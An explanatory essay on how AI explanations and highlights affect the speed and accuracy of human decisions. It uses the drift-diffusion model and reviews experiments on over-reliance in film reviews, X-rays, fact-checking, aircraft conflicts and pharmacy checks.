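Even informative highlighted words can mislead someone who doesn't ask why the software chose them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, an algorithm sees every feature of a case and reveals a few of them to a person, who must fill in the rest. A "sophisticated" person takes into account how the algorithm chose the features, while a "naive" person takes them at face value, as if their selection carried no information.

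One of their examples has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or some odd number, say 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may reveal only one feature. It reveals the first if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated person can always work out the hidden feature. For example, if the algorithm reveals that the second is 9, the sum must be even, so the first is 1.

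A naive person who sees only the first feature guesses 4.5 for the second, halfway between 0 and 9, and is always wrong by 4.5. Averaged over all four combinations, the squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always revealed the second feature. This gap grows without limit as the larger number grows, so a method that is perfect for one kind of reader can be arbitrarily bad for another.

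Showing more features doesn't necessarily help. Guo and Spiess simulated a naive reader who had to form a picture of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, including their value. The reader's picture was more accurate with ten features chosen separately for each home than with all 43 features other than the price. This is encouraging for highlighting, since ten features are also quicker to read. But the algorithm used each home's reported value to choose the ten features. An AI system that has to estimate the answer can't do this, and when its estimate is wrong, it may highlight features that make the wrong answer look right.

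Unlike the people in this model, the woman can read the whole review, but if she reads only the highlights, she is in the same position as they are. If she interprets "tedious" and "a waste of the cast" naively, she will assume that the rest of the review is probably similar. If she is sophisticated, she will recognize that the software highlights whatever most influenced the classifier's output, so she can infer little about the last paragraph from its lack of highlights. The naive interpretation is also quicker, because it gives her no reason to read on. This last point is an inference from the model, which does not include reading time.

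### What speed and accuracy can establish

Schmidt and Biessmann proposed that decisions that are both faster and more accurate indicate understanding. Lai and Tan's experiment contains a counterexample. The fastest of their nine groups, which averaged 8.3 minutes for the whole session, was also the most accurate, yet it saw no explanation. It saw only the classifier's label and a statement that the classifier was 87% accurate. Session times are a crude measure of decision time because they include the practice reviews and a closing survey. Still, nothing had pointed these people to any feature of the reviews, and they were quick and comparatively accurate because they followed a good classifier.

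| Premise | What speed alone establishes | What speed with higher accuracy establishes | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation changed what people attended to | Nothing, since people can speed up without reading it | Little, since following the label can produce both | Eye-tracking |
| The marked features were informative | Nothing | Little if the AI is more accurate than the people | Random highlights, or the ideal reader's score from the marked features |
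| Less searching saved the time | Only that some time was saved | That the saving did not cost accuracy overall | Eye-tracking of the unmarked parts |
| Nothing else saved time | Nothing | That boredom or carelessness is unlikely to be the whole cause | A group with advice only, random order, and a check for falling accuracy during the session |

Lai and Tan ran the last of these checks and found no decline over the 20 reviews, so loss of interest is a less likely explanation of their results.

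Faster and more accurate decisions are stronger evidence when people also outperform the AI. People can't beat both the AI and their own unaided accuracy by copying every answer, or by copying some and working alone on the rest, unless their choice of when to copy is related to who is likely to be right. Someone who beats both while working faster must therefore be catching some of the AI's mistakes. The explanation still may not deserve the credit. In the three ambiguous results in Fok and Weld's table, people beat the AI just as well when they saw only its answer and confidence.

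## Three ways a decision can become faster

The woman with the film reviews might save eight seconds because the highlights give her better evidence, because she settles for less evidence, or because she leans towards the AI's label before she starts reading. The drift-diffusion model, a mathematical model of choices between two options, represents each change with a different number. Researchers can use it to work out how each change would affect speed and accuracy, and to estimate from people's decisions which change took place.

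### The speed-accuracy trade-off

A simple tally shows why people make more errors when they decide faster on the same evidence. Suppose the woman is reading a negative review and counts clues as she goes. Each clue that suggests "negative" adds one to her tally, and each clue that suggests "positive" subtracts one. She stops as soon as one answer is ahead by a margin that she chose in advance. If each clue points the right way 70% of the time, independently of the others, her margin has these effects:

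| Margin | Correct answers | Average number of clues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 |

With a margin of *k*, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + (0.3/0.7)^*k*). For a margin of two, that is 1/(1 + 0.184), or 84.5%. With a margin of one, a single misleading clue causes a mistake. Each extra point of accuracy takes more clues as the margin grows. Going from one to two takes 2.4 extra clues and adds 14.5 points, while going from two to three takes three more clues and adds only eight points.

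Better clues avoid the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If each clue pointed the right way 80% of the time, a margin of two would give 94.1% correct answers after an average of 2.9 clues, which is faster and more accurate than before.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model replaces the separate clues with a continuous stream of noisy evidence. The tally drifts towards the correct answer on average but wobbles on the way, and the person decides when it reaches one of two boundaries. Four numbers describe the process:

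- The drift rate, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer accumulates. It is high when the case is clear.
- The boundary separation, *a*, is the distance between the two boundaries. A cautious person has a large one.
- The starting point, *z*, is where the tally begins. Halfway between the boundaries means no preference. A start nearer one boundary is a starting-point bias, which, according to *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, can reflect prior knowledge, expectations or an initial preference.
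- The non-decision time covers everything else, such as taking in the screen and pressing the button. It adds the same amount to every response, so the calculations below leave it out.

Let the wrong answer's boundary be at 0 and the correct answer's at *a*. If the noise has size 1 and the tally starts halfway, then

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−*av*))

mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) · tanh(*av*/2)

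Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *av* grows. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give the same formulas with the boundaries equally far above and below zero. They also note that the model is the continuous version of a statistical procedure that needs the fewest observations, on average, for a given error rate. Someone who decides this way therefore can't get faster on the same evidence without making more errors.

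A head start needs more general formulas:

P(correct) = (1 − exp(−2*vz*))/(1 − exp(−2*va*))

mean decision time = (*a* · P(correct) − *z*)/*v*

The formula for time divides the average distance the tally moves by its average speed. The tally starts at *z* and finishes at *a* if the person is right and at 0 if not, so its average finishing point is *a* · P(correct) and the average distance is *a* · P(correct) − *z*.

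### Better evidence, less caution and a head start

Suppose the woman's drift rate without highlights is 0.8, her boundary separation is 2, and she starts midway between the boundaries. Then *av* is 1.6, and she is right with probability 1/(1 + 0.202), or 83.2%. Her mean decision time is 1.25 × 0.664 = 0.83 in arbitrary units. If one unit were 20 seconds, she would take about 17 seconds on average.

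If the highlights give her better evidence and raise her drift rate to 1.2, her accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−2.4)) = 91.7% and her decision time is 0.833 × 0.834 = 0.69.

Suppose instead that the highlights only make her less cautious. Her drift rate stays at 0.8, but her boundary separation falls to 1.8. Her accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(−1.44)) = 80.8%, and her decision time is 1.125 × 0.617 = 0.69.

Finally, suppose the highlights make the AI's label look so convincing that she starts closer to it, with everything else as it was at first. When the AI is right, she starts at 1.4 out of 2:

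- P(correct) = (1 − exp(−2.24))/(1 − exp(−3.2)) = 0.8935/0.9592 = 93.2%
- mean time = (2 × 0.9315 − 1.4)/0.8 = 0.579

When the AI is wrong, the same head start takes her towards the wrong answer, so she starts at 0.6:

- P(correct) = (1 − exp(−0.96))/(1 − exp(−3.2)) = 0.6171/0.9592 = 64.3%
- mean time = (2 × 0.6433 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.858

If the AI is right 80% of the time, her average accuracy is 0.8 × 93.2% + 0.2 × 64.3% = 87.4%, and her average time is 0.8 × 0.579 + 0.2 × 0.858 = 0.63.

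| | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct on average | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 0.83 |
| Better evidence | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0.69 |
| Less caution | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 0.69 |
| Head start | 93.2% | 64.3% | 87.4% | 0.63 |

Better evidence and less caution save the same amount of time, so a study that recorded only times could not distinguish them. Measuring average accuracy as well would reveal the loss of caution but not the head start, which improves on the original in both average time and average accuracy. Out of 100 reviews, the head start leads the woman to get about eight more right among the 80 where the AI is right and about four fewer right among the 20 where it is wrong. Only better evidence fits the claim that the highlights pointed her to the informative features.

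A head start would save time even if the AI's advice were worthless. If the AI were right half the time, the woman's average decision time would be 0.72, still shorter than without highlights, but her accuracy would fall to 78.7%.

People should lean towards the AI's answer if it is usually right, so a head start is not necessarily a mistake. In this example, it raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 65% of the time. But that gain comes from leaning towards the AI's label, which the woman could have done without any highlights.

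The head start also makes agreeing with the AI faster than disagreeing. In this example, the woman takes an average of 0.55 to accept the AI's label and 1.03 to reject it, whether the AI is right or wrong. In the other three rows of the table, her correct and incorrect answers take equally long on average.

*From DDMs to DNNs* (Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth, 2023) reviews studies in which laypeople inferred from a fast response that the person had found the choice easy. In the drift diffusion model, that inference is safe only if the boundaries and the starting point have not changed.

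### Estimating the mechanism from real decisions

Several of these changes can happen together. If the highlights raised the woman's drift rate to 1.2 and made her lower her boundary separation to 1.6, she would be right 87.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the head start. To separate the mechanisms, researchers therefore fit the model to the data by finding the drift rate, boundary separation, starting point and non-decision time that best reproduce people's choices and the full distribution of their times, including the times of their wrong answers.

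Experiments offer some support for interpreting the numbers this way. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) list the usual findings in their tutorial on this family of models, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*: asking people to be careful raises the amount of evidence they require, making one answer more common or more profitable biases them towards it, and making the options easier to tell apart speeds up accumulation. They add that manipulations rarely change only one number. A fitted boundary separation is therefore a reasonable measure of caution, but other factors can also affect it.

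### The placebo effect of an imaginary AI

People can accumulate evidence faster when they wrongly believe an AI is helping them. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. Each of 64 people completed 400 trials. During half of the trials, the screen showed that an AI system was active. The researchers had told participants that this system would adapt the task to their performance and to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. There was no AI, and the pace varied at random throughout.

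With the imaginary AI "active", responses took 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and 90.1% were correct instead of 89.4%. These averages exclude six people who did not do the task properly. In the fitted model, a higher drift rate accounted for the change. Boundary separation also rose slightly, meaning people were a little more cautious, which alone would have slowed them down.

In the film-review example, a higher drift rate indicated a useful explanation. Here it rose although nothing on the screen made the letters easier to recognise. Perhaps people concentrated harder when they thought an AI was involved. The drift rate depends on attention as well as evidence, so researchers who found a higher drift rate with highlights would still need a control, such as random highlights, before attributing the increase to the marked words.

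The effect was small, at about 1% of response time. Practice made participants faster by more than three times as much between the first and second halves of the session, though the researchers balanced this across conditions by varying their order. It is also unclear whether belief in the AI caused the effect. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in it, and Kloft and colleagues found no difference in the effect between believers and doubters.

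Telling people that an AI is poor may not stop them from expecting it to help. The researchers told about half of the participants that the system worsened performance and increased stress, but these people still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description, and they also expected to be faster and perform better overall. This was true even of the group that had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing.

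Earlier placebo experiments, which Kloft and colleagues summarise, had mainly found changes in how people felt and in the risks they took. Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected an adaptive AI to help them thought they had performed better, and Villa and colleagues found that high expectations led to riskier decisions.

### Automated advice about aircraft

Experiments with real advice have produced a different pattern. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (2021), Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues asked 24 people to judge whether pairs of aircraft would come too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, with eight seconds for each, and received advice on half of them. The advice was right 90% of the time. The researchers compared the advised decisions with unaided decisions about closely matched pairs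 of aircraft.

| | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy unaided | Time with advice | Time unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

The times are for correct answers only. Weighting the two rows by how often the advice was right gives an average accuracy of about 92% with advice, three points higher than without it, even though accuracy fell by 16 points when the advice was wrong. The accuracy figures therefore resemble those of the head start, but decisions were no faster.

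Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted a relative of the drift-diffusion model in which each answer has its own tally, and the first tally to reach its threshold determines the decision. In this model, advice can speed up the tally for the recommended answer or slow down the tally for the other one. They found that it mostly slowed the other tally. This explains why right advice improved accuracy without saving time, since slowing the tally for the wrong answer prevents errors but does not bring the right answer any sooner. Wrong advice slowed the tally for the right answer, so people took longer to reach it.

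The researchers also tested a version of the model in which the advice could shift the thresholds, which is mathematically equivalent to a head start, and found no support for it. Caution barely changed. In the second of two sessions, people required slightly less evidence with advice than without, but simulations suggested this hardly affected their performance.

The drift-diffusion model has only one tally, so if the woman counts the AI's answer as evidence, the effect would appear as a change in drift rate. Suppose her drift rate is 1.2 when the AI is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, with a boundary separation of 2. She is right 91.7% of the time when the AI is right and 69.0% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is right 80% of the time, her overall accuracy is 87.1% and her mean decision time is 0.75. A researcher who estimated a single drift rate for all her decisions would find that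 it had risen, and might conclude that the highlights had improved her evidence. Separate estimates for right and wrong advice would show that she was partly counting the AI's answer as evidence.

The payment scheme may have discouraged people from leaning on the aid. Wrongly accepting its advice cost them nine times as much as wrongly rejecting it. They did not know the exact figure, but they had been told in the instructions that the penalty was much larger. The aid was also about as accurate as they were. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same aircraft task, compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. According to the paper, people mainly used the less reliable aid's advice as a check on their own judgement, but accumulated evidence directly from the more reliable aid's advice. Those who did so more also trusted the aid more.

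Direct use of advice can speed people up, because the recommended answer gains support before they have examined the case. People are also likely to use advice this way in many studies of explanations, where the AI is often much better at the task than the participants, as the classifier was in Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews.

This line of research has also found that people can become less cautious. In their 2026 tutorial, Strickland and colleagues refit data from an experiment in which people judged aircraft conflicts, sometimes while also watching for particular call signs. When people had only the conflicts to judge, they required less evidence with automated advice than without it.

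### Agreeing with advice about X-rays

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran two experiments in which 46 laypeople looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. Participants were told that the advice came from an AI in one half of the session and from people in the other. Those people were described as fellow participants in the first experiment and as radiologists in the second. The advice was right about 65% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

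Participants took longer to decide with AI advice than with human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds in the second. In the fitted model, which again kept a separate tally for each answer, this difference came from slightly more caution with the AI, while evidence accumulated equally fast for both kinds of adviser. The researchers also report that participants had a head start towards agreeing with the advice, which was 5 to 30 times as large as the difference in caution.

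That head start is uncertain because the researchers let it differ between right and wrong advice. A person can't know whether advice is right before looking at the X-ray, so a true head start should be the same in both cases. In the second experiment, people were estimated to need less evidence to agree with wrong AI advice than to disagree with it (3.03 against 4.43 in the model's units), but more evidence to agree with right advice than to disagree with it (4.37 against 3.01). Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same thresholds whether or not the aircraft were in conflict.

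Nor do the experiments show whether advice made people faster, since everyone had advice on every X-ray.

### Explanations and fitted models

None of the experiments described so far included explanations. Few studies yet combine explanations with this kind of modelling, and two papers from 2026 come closest to testing what the woman's highlights do.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) used the drift-diffusion formulas to simulate people who read an explanation of how an AI classifies wines or mushrooms. The explanation was either a weight for each attribute or a decision tree. In the simulation, evidence was strong if the weighted attributes mostly favored the same answer, or if the values were far from the tree's cut-offs. Across 27,600 responses from 340 people, the simulation matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did.

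The participants were predicting the AI's output, not the wine's true quality, so the results don't show whether people would catch the AI's mistakes. A separate part of the simulation sets the amount of effort by weighing the chance of being right against the time required, so that amount is not an independent estimate of people's caution.

In the other study, the task had a true answer, but the analysis did not use decision times. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. People who saw only its recommendation were the fastest of five groups, at 28.9 seconds, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

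Benk and Miller analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures separately how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how readily they give one of the answers. People who saw a recommendation were more ready to say the theme was present than people who worked without AI, and the estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Benk and Miller describe this as a lower threshold for sufficient evidence.

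The result doesn't establish that the fast group had become less cautious. In the drift-diffusion model, a less cautious person needs less evidence for either answer. Benk and Miller measured a shift towards one answer, "present", which is closer to a starting-point bias. It wasn't necessarily a bias towards the AI's answer, because the AI could also say that the theme was absent. To find out why people were faster, the researchers would have to model the decision times as well.

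### Long reading tasks

Fitting the drift-diffusion model to the times from Benk and Miller's study, or from many other studies of explanations, would be difficult. Boag, Strickland and colleagues point out in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* that researchers historically applied such models only to simple decision tasks, though they have recently extended them to more realistic ones. The letter task took 0.6 seconds and the aircraft task about two, whereas the woman takes 20 seconds and spends much of that time reading.

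In the basic model, evidence arrives at a constant average rate throughout a decision. That wouldn't be true of Fok and Weld's example of a review that turns against the film at the end, because the tally would move towards "positive" and then reverse. Highlights might also lead the woman to read the last paragraph first, and a single drift rate can't represent that change in reading order.

Reading time is a further difficulty because the model counts everything except weighing evidence as non-decision time, but readers take in evidence as they read. Rawshan and colleagues handle this by adding one second for each item read and two for each mental calculation. This is workable for a table of six attributes, but much less so for a page of prose.

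Even in short tasks, the simplest version of the model doesn't fit all the data. With a central starting point, correct and incorrect answers should take equally long on average. In the letter experiment, incorrect answers took between 719 and 739 milliseconds, more than 100 milliseconds above the overall average. Fuller versions of the model can produce slow errors by letting the drift rate vary from one case to the next, but they need more data because they have more numbers to estimate.

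Most studies of explanations collect far too few decisions for this. Benk and Miller collected 20 from each person. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues collected 2,400, and they stress that reliable estimates depend more on the number of decisions per person than on the number of people. The standard drift-diffusion model also handles only two options, so a diagnosis with four possible answers needs a model with a separate tally of evidence for each.

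For studies too small to fit a model, Strickland and colleagues suggest looking for the pattern they found, in which right advice raised accuracy, while wrong advice lowered it and slowed people down. Researchers can check for this with ordinary averages if the log records whether the advice was right in each case.

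## Speed gains when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The head-start example showed that decisions can become faster and more accurate on average while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose the woman now labels 100 film reviews with a better AI, which suggests the right label for 90 of them.

| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels when the AI is right | 80 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
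| Correct labels when the AI is wrong | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Correct labels overall | 87 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Average time | 20 s | 12 s |

The highlights save eight seconds a review and she gets one more review right. But her wrong-advice accuracy, the share of correct human decisions among the cases where the AI's advice is wrong, has fallen from 70% to 30%. Average accuracy hides this because it is a weighted sum. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, then

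average accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (wrong-advice accuracy)

Here *p* is 0.9, so a 40-point fall in accuracy when the AI is wrong lowers average accuracy by only four points, and five extra correct labels among the other 90 reviews more than make up for it. The more often the AI is right, the less average accuracy and average decision time show about what people do when it is wrong.

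### The same saving with right and wrong advice

An experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2024 reported time and accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. Its 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays. They opened each X-ray first and, when they were ready, saw a suggested diagnosis, which they could accept, edit or reject. They were told the advice came from an AI system, but radiologists had prepared both the advice and the explanations. The diagnosis was right for six randomly chosen X-rays and wrong for the other two.

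Some physicians saw boxes around the regions of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's. Decision time covered how long the physicians considered the advice and excluded their first look at the X-ray.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
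| Time on advice, advice right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time on advice, advice wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Physicians who saw boxes on the X-ray were almost four seconds faster whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. If the boxes saved time only by leading physicians to the informative part of the X-ray, they should have saved less time when they marked evidence for a wrong diagnosis.

When the advice was right, accuracy was significantly higher with boxes. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point difference was not significant, but there were only 191 such decisions with boxes and 238 with example images. A rough calculation that treats these decisions as independent gives a range for the effect of the boxes from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 6. The boxes may therefore have made physicians noticeably worse at catching the AI's mistakes, or made no difference.

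It is much clearer that wrong advice misled both groups. On an X-ray that showed a collapsed lung, 97% of physicians were correct when the advice was correct, and 26% when the advice was pneumonia. But every physician received an explanation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether boxes save time compared with advice alone. Physicians may simply need longer to compare two X-rays than to look at a box.

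The formula above gives the average accuracy that these physicians would have reached with a better or worse AI:

| Share of right advice | Boxes | Example image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40.9% | 40.9% | 0 |
| 50% | 58.2% | 55.7% | +2.5 |
| 75% | 75.5% | 70.5% | +5.0 |
| 90% | 85.9% | 79.4% | +6.5 |
| 95% | 89.3% | 82.3% | +7.0 |

The boxes raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. In the bottom row, physicians with boxes average 89.3% accuracy but still miss 76% of the AI's mistakes. The calculation assumes that physicians behave the same way however accurate the AI is. They would probably check a more accurate AI less, which would further lower their accuracy when its advice is wrong.

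In fact-checking, the time saving is larger and the loss of accuracy is clearer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge whether claims written to fool readers were true. Sixteen workers could read ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. Another 16 read a short paragraph that ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) had written from the same passages to explain why the claim was true or false.

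Workers took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%, compared with 59% for workers who saw only the claim. Anyone who stopped there would probably recommend the explanations. Si and colleagues then separated the claims by whether ChatGPT had answered correctly, and included two further groups:

| What workers saw | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
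|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for "true" and one for "false" | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, workers who saw its explanation were less accurate than random guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on those it got right, so the time saved was again about the same whether its advice was right or wrong.

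The near-tie in average accuracy depends on how often ChatGPT was right. It was right on 78% of the claims when it had the passages to draw on, but on only 59.5% without them. If workers had followed those less accurate answers just as readily, their average accuracy would have been 0.595 × 87% + 0.405 × 35%, or about 66%, well below the 73% with passages. With a model that was right 90% of the time, it would have been about 82%. In both calculations, the explanation still saves a minute and a half, and workers still catch 35% of the model's mistakes.

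Workers who copied every ChatGPT answer would have scored 78%, four points above the group's average. This may be why, among workers with explanations, the slower ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54, though from only 16 people). The experiment also does not show how much the explanations themselves contributed, because workers with an explanation also saw ChatGPT's answer, workers with passages saw no answer, and no group saw the answer alone.

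### Fast agreement as a sign of trust

The X-ray experiment used decision time in two measures. The first, "diagnostic efficiency", treats fewer seconds as better. The second, "simple trust", is the percentage by which a physician's diagnosis matched the advice, divided by the decision time in seconds. A physician who accepts the advice in full after 10 seconds would score 10, and one who takes 20 seconds would score 5. Quick rejection gives a large negative score, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero. Simple trust, which the paper describes as "reliance without verification", infers trust from behaviour, as does Schmidt and Biessmann's trust coefficient.

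Boxes raised simple trust significantly and by similar amounts whether the advice was right or wrong. According to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. The experiment only partly supports this warning. Physicians agreed with wrong advice sooner when they saw boxes, but the evidence that they agreed with it more often is weak.

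A high score also doesn't prove that a physician skipped verification. Someone who looks at the box, sees the collapsed lung and accepts the advice after 10 seconds gets the same score as someone who accepts it without looking. Quick agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, because a proper check might have revealed the mistake. Some physicians may still have checked and missed it. Physicians could reopen the X-ray after reading the advice, so a record of who did would be more direct evidence of checking than decision time.

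Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, also interpret fast agreement as over-reliance. They asked 23 doctors, nurses and other clinicians whether to admit or discharge ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19. A real decision tool, CORONET, gave each patient a score from 0 to 3 and recommended discharge for scores below 1. For the first five patients, the clinicians saw the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a bar chart of the features that contributed to the score and a plot showing where the patient fell among earlier patients.

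| Median time per patient | Followed the tool | Went against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–5, score only | 48 s | 61 s |
| Patients 6–10, score and explanation | 38 s | 84 s |

The drop from 48 to 38 seconds was statistically significant, but the rise from 61 to 84 was not. Total time did not differ significantly between the two halves. Wysocki and colleagues reported their finding under the heading "Quicker decisions due to over-reliance on explanations".

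The study tested for over-reliance. CORONET bases its recommendations only on the severity of COVID-19, so it wrongly recommended discharging two patients who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. One of them, Daniel, was among the first five patients and was shown without an explanation. Of the 23 clinicians, 15 (65%) followed the tool and discharged him. The other patient, Christine, was shown with an explanation, and 11 clinicians (48%) discharged her. If explanations had increased over-reliance, more clinicians should have followed the tool for Christine than for Daniel, but fewer did.

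This result doesn't show that explanations protected anyone, because each half of the study had only one wrong recommendation, and the two concerned different patients. Daniel had kidney problems after chemotherapy three days earlier, and Christine's recent chemotherapy was the reason to admit her. Clinicians may have found one danger easier to spot than the other. To separate the effect of the explanation from differences between the patients, the researchers would have had to show each case with an explanation to some clinicians and without one to others.

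The times don't establish over-reliance either. When the tool was right, nearly 88% of clinicians on average made the correct decision, or roughly 81 of the 92 such decisions in each half. Even counting the clinicians who followed the tool's wrong recommendation on Daniel or Christine, more than four-fifths of the agreements in each half were with correct recommendations. A clinician who agrees with a correct recommendation in 38 seconds may have checked it properly. The most relevant times would be those for agreeing with the two wrong recommendations, but Wysocki and colleagues do not report them separately.

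Everyone saw the patients in the same order, with all the explanations in the second half. By then the clinicians knew the layout of the case descriptions, and some may have been losing interest. Wysocki and colleagues had expected the questionnaire to take about 30 minutes, but half of the clinicians finished within 16. They acknowledge that their questionnaire can't rule out practice or lost interest as causes of the speed gain.

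Practice and boredom should have shortened disagreements too, but they became longer. Explanations may have made clinicians think harder before overruling the tool, as Wysocki and colleagues suggest. But each half had only about 20 disagreements. In the second half, roughly half of them were about Christine, so the median of 84 seconds may mostly reflect how long people took over one difficult patient.

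### What people thought before they saw the advice

Wysocki and colleagues also suggest that explanations made clinicians more confident in opinions they already held, an effect known as confirmation bias. They recorded only one decision per patient, after the recommendation, so they could not know what the clinicians had thought beforehand. A clinician who agreed with the recommendation after 38 seconds may have reached the same conclusion alone or may have given up a different one.

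*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* recorded people's first opinions before they saw the AI's suggestions. Its 283 participants used data such as grades and unpaid tuition to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, and the AI was right for 11 of the 15 students. When the AI agreed with a participant's first opinion, this cut the time they took to make their second decision by nearly half, regardless of the type of explanation and even without one.

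People probably paid little attention to explanations of suggestions they already agreed with. In the explanation for one student, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the plainly wrong option. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that student. Of the participants who were shown the explanation and had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers first took this as a sign that people weren't trying, but participants who decided quickly were at least as accurate as the rest.

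| Time for the second decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Under 2 s | 75.1% |
| 2–5 s | 73.3% |
| 5–20 s | 72.7% |
| Over 20 s | 66.8% |

The speed-accuracy trade-off would lead us to expect the opposite. A likely reason is that the fast decisions include most of the cases where the AI agreed. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 57% of students, and 84% of those shared answers would be right:

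- both right: 0.655 × 0.73 = 0.478
- both wrong: 0.345 × 0.27 = 0.093
- right when they agree: 0.478/(0.478 + 0.093) = 84%

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. At these rates, about 55% of their final answers after a disagreement would be right, and overall accuracy would be about 72%, close to the 72.3% the researchers recorded. Agreement alone could therefore make the fast decisions more accurate than the slow ones, even if nobody read an explanation.

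Switching also shows whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. They found the explanations convincing in both cases and could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Participants who had used AI before switched less often, 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

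A drawback of asking for a first choice is that it changes the task. People who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it, perhaps because they had become attached to it. Few systems in everyday use require people to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

### Two kinds of wrong advice

Even people's accuracy when the AI is wrong can hide differences between kinds of AI mistake. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it. The AI could wrongly accept a bottle of the wrong pills, which might harm a patient, or wrongly reject a correct one, which means the pharmacist has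 to check it again.

Half of the pharmacists saw a display that marked whether the pills matched in imprint, colour, shape and scoring. The other half also saw a histogram of the probabilities the AI gave its predictions.

| Advice, with trials out of 100 | Simple display | With histogram |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepts correct pills (60) | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly rejects wrong pills (22) | 91.8% | 96.1% |
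| Wrongly rejects correct pills (16) | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrongly accepts wrong pills (2) | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Pharmacists with the histogram were faster than those with the simple display in all four situations. They were more accurate in three of the situations but less accurate on average, because the remaining one made up 60 of the 100 trials.

Pharmacists with the histogram were faster than pharmacists without AI help in three of the four situations. When the AI wrongly rejected correct pills, they were slower than the pharmacists without help, at 7.6 seconds, and their accuracy was 86.2%, while pharmacists without AI accepted 94.6% of correct bottles. Pharmacists with the simple display were no faster than those without help in any situation.

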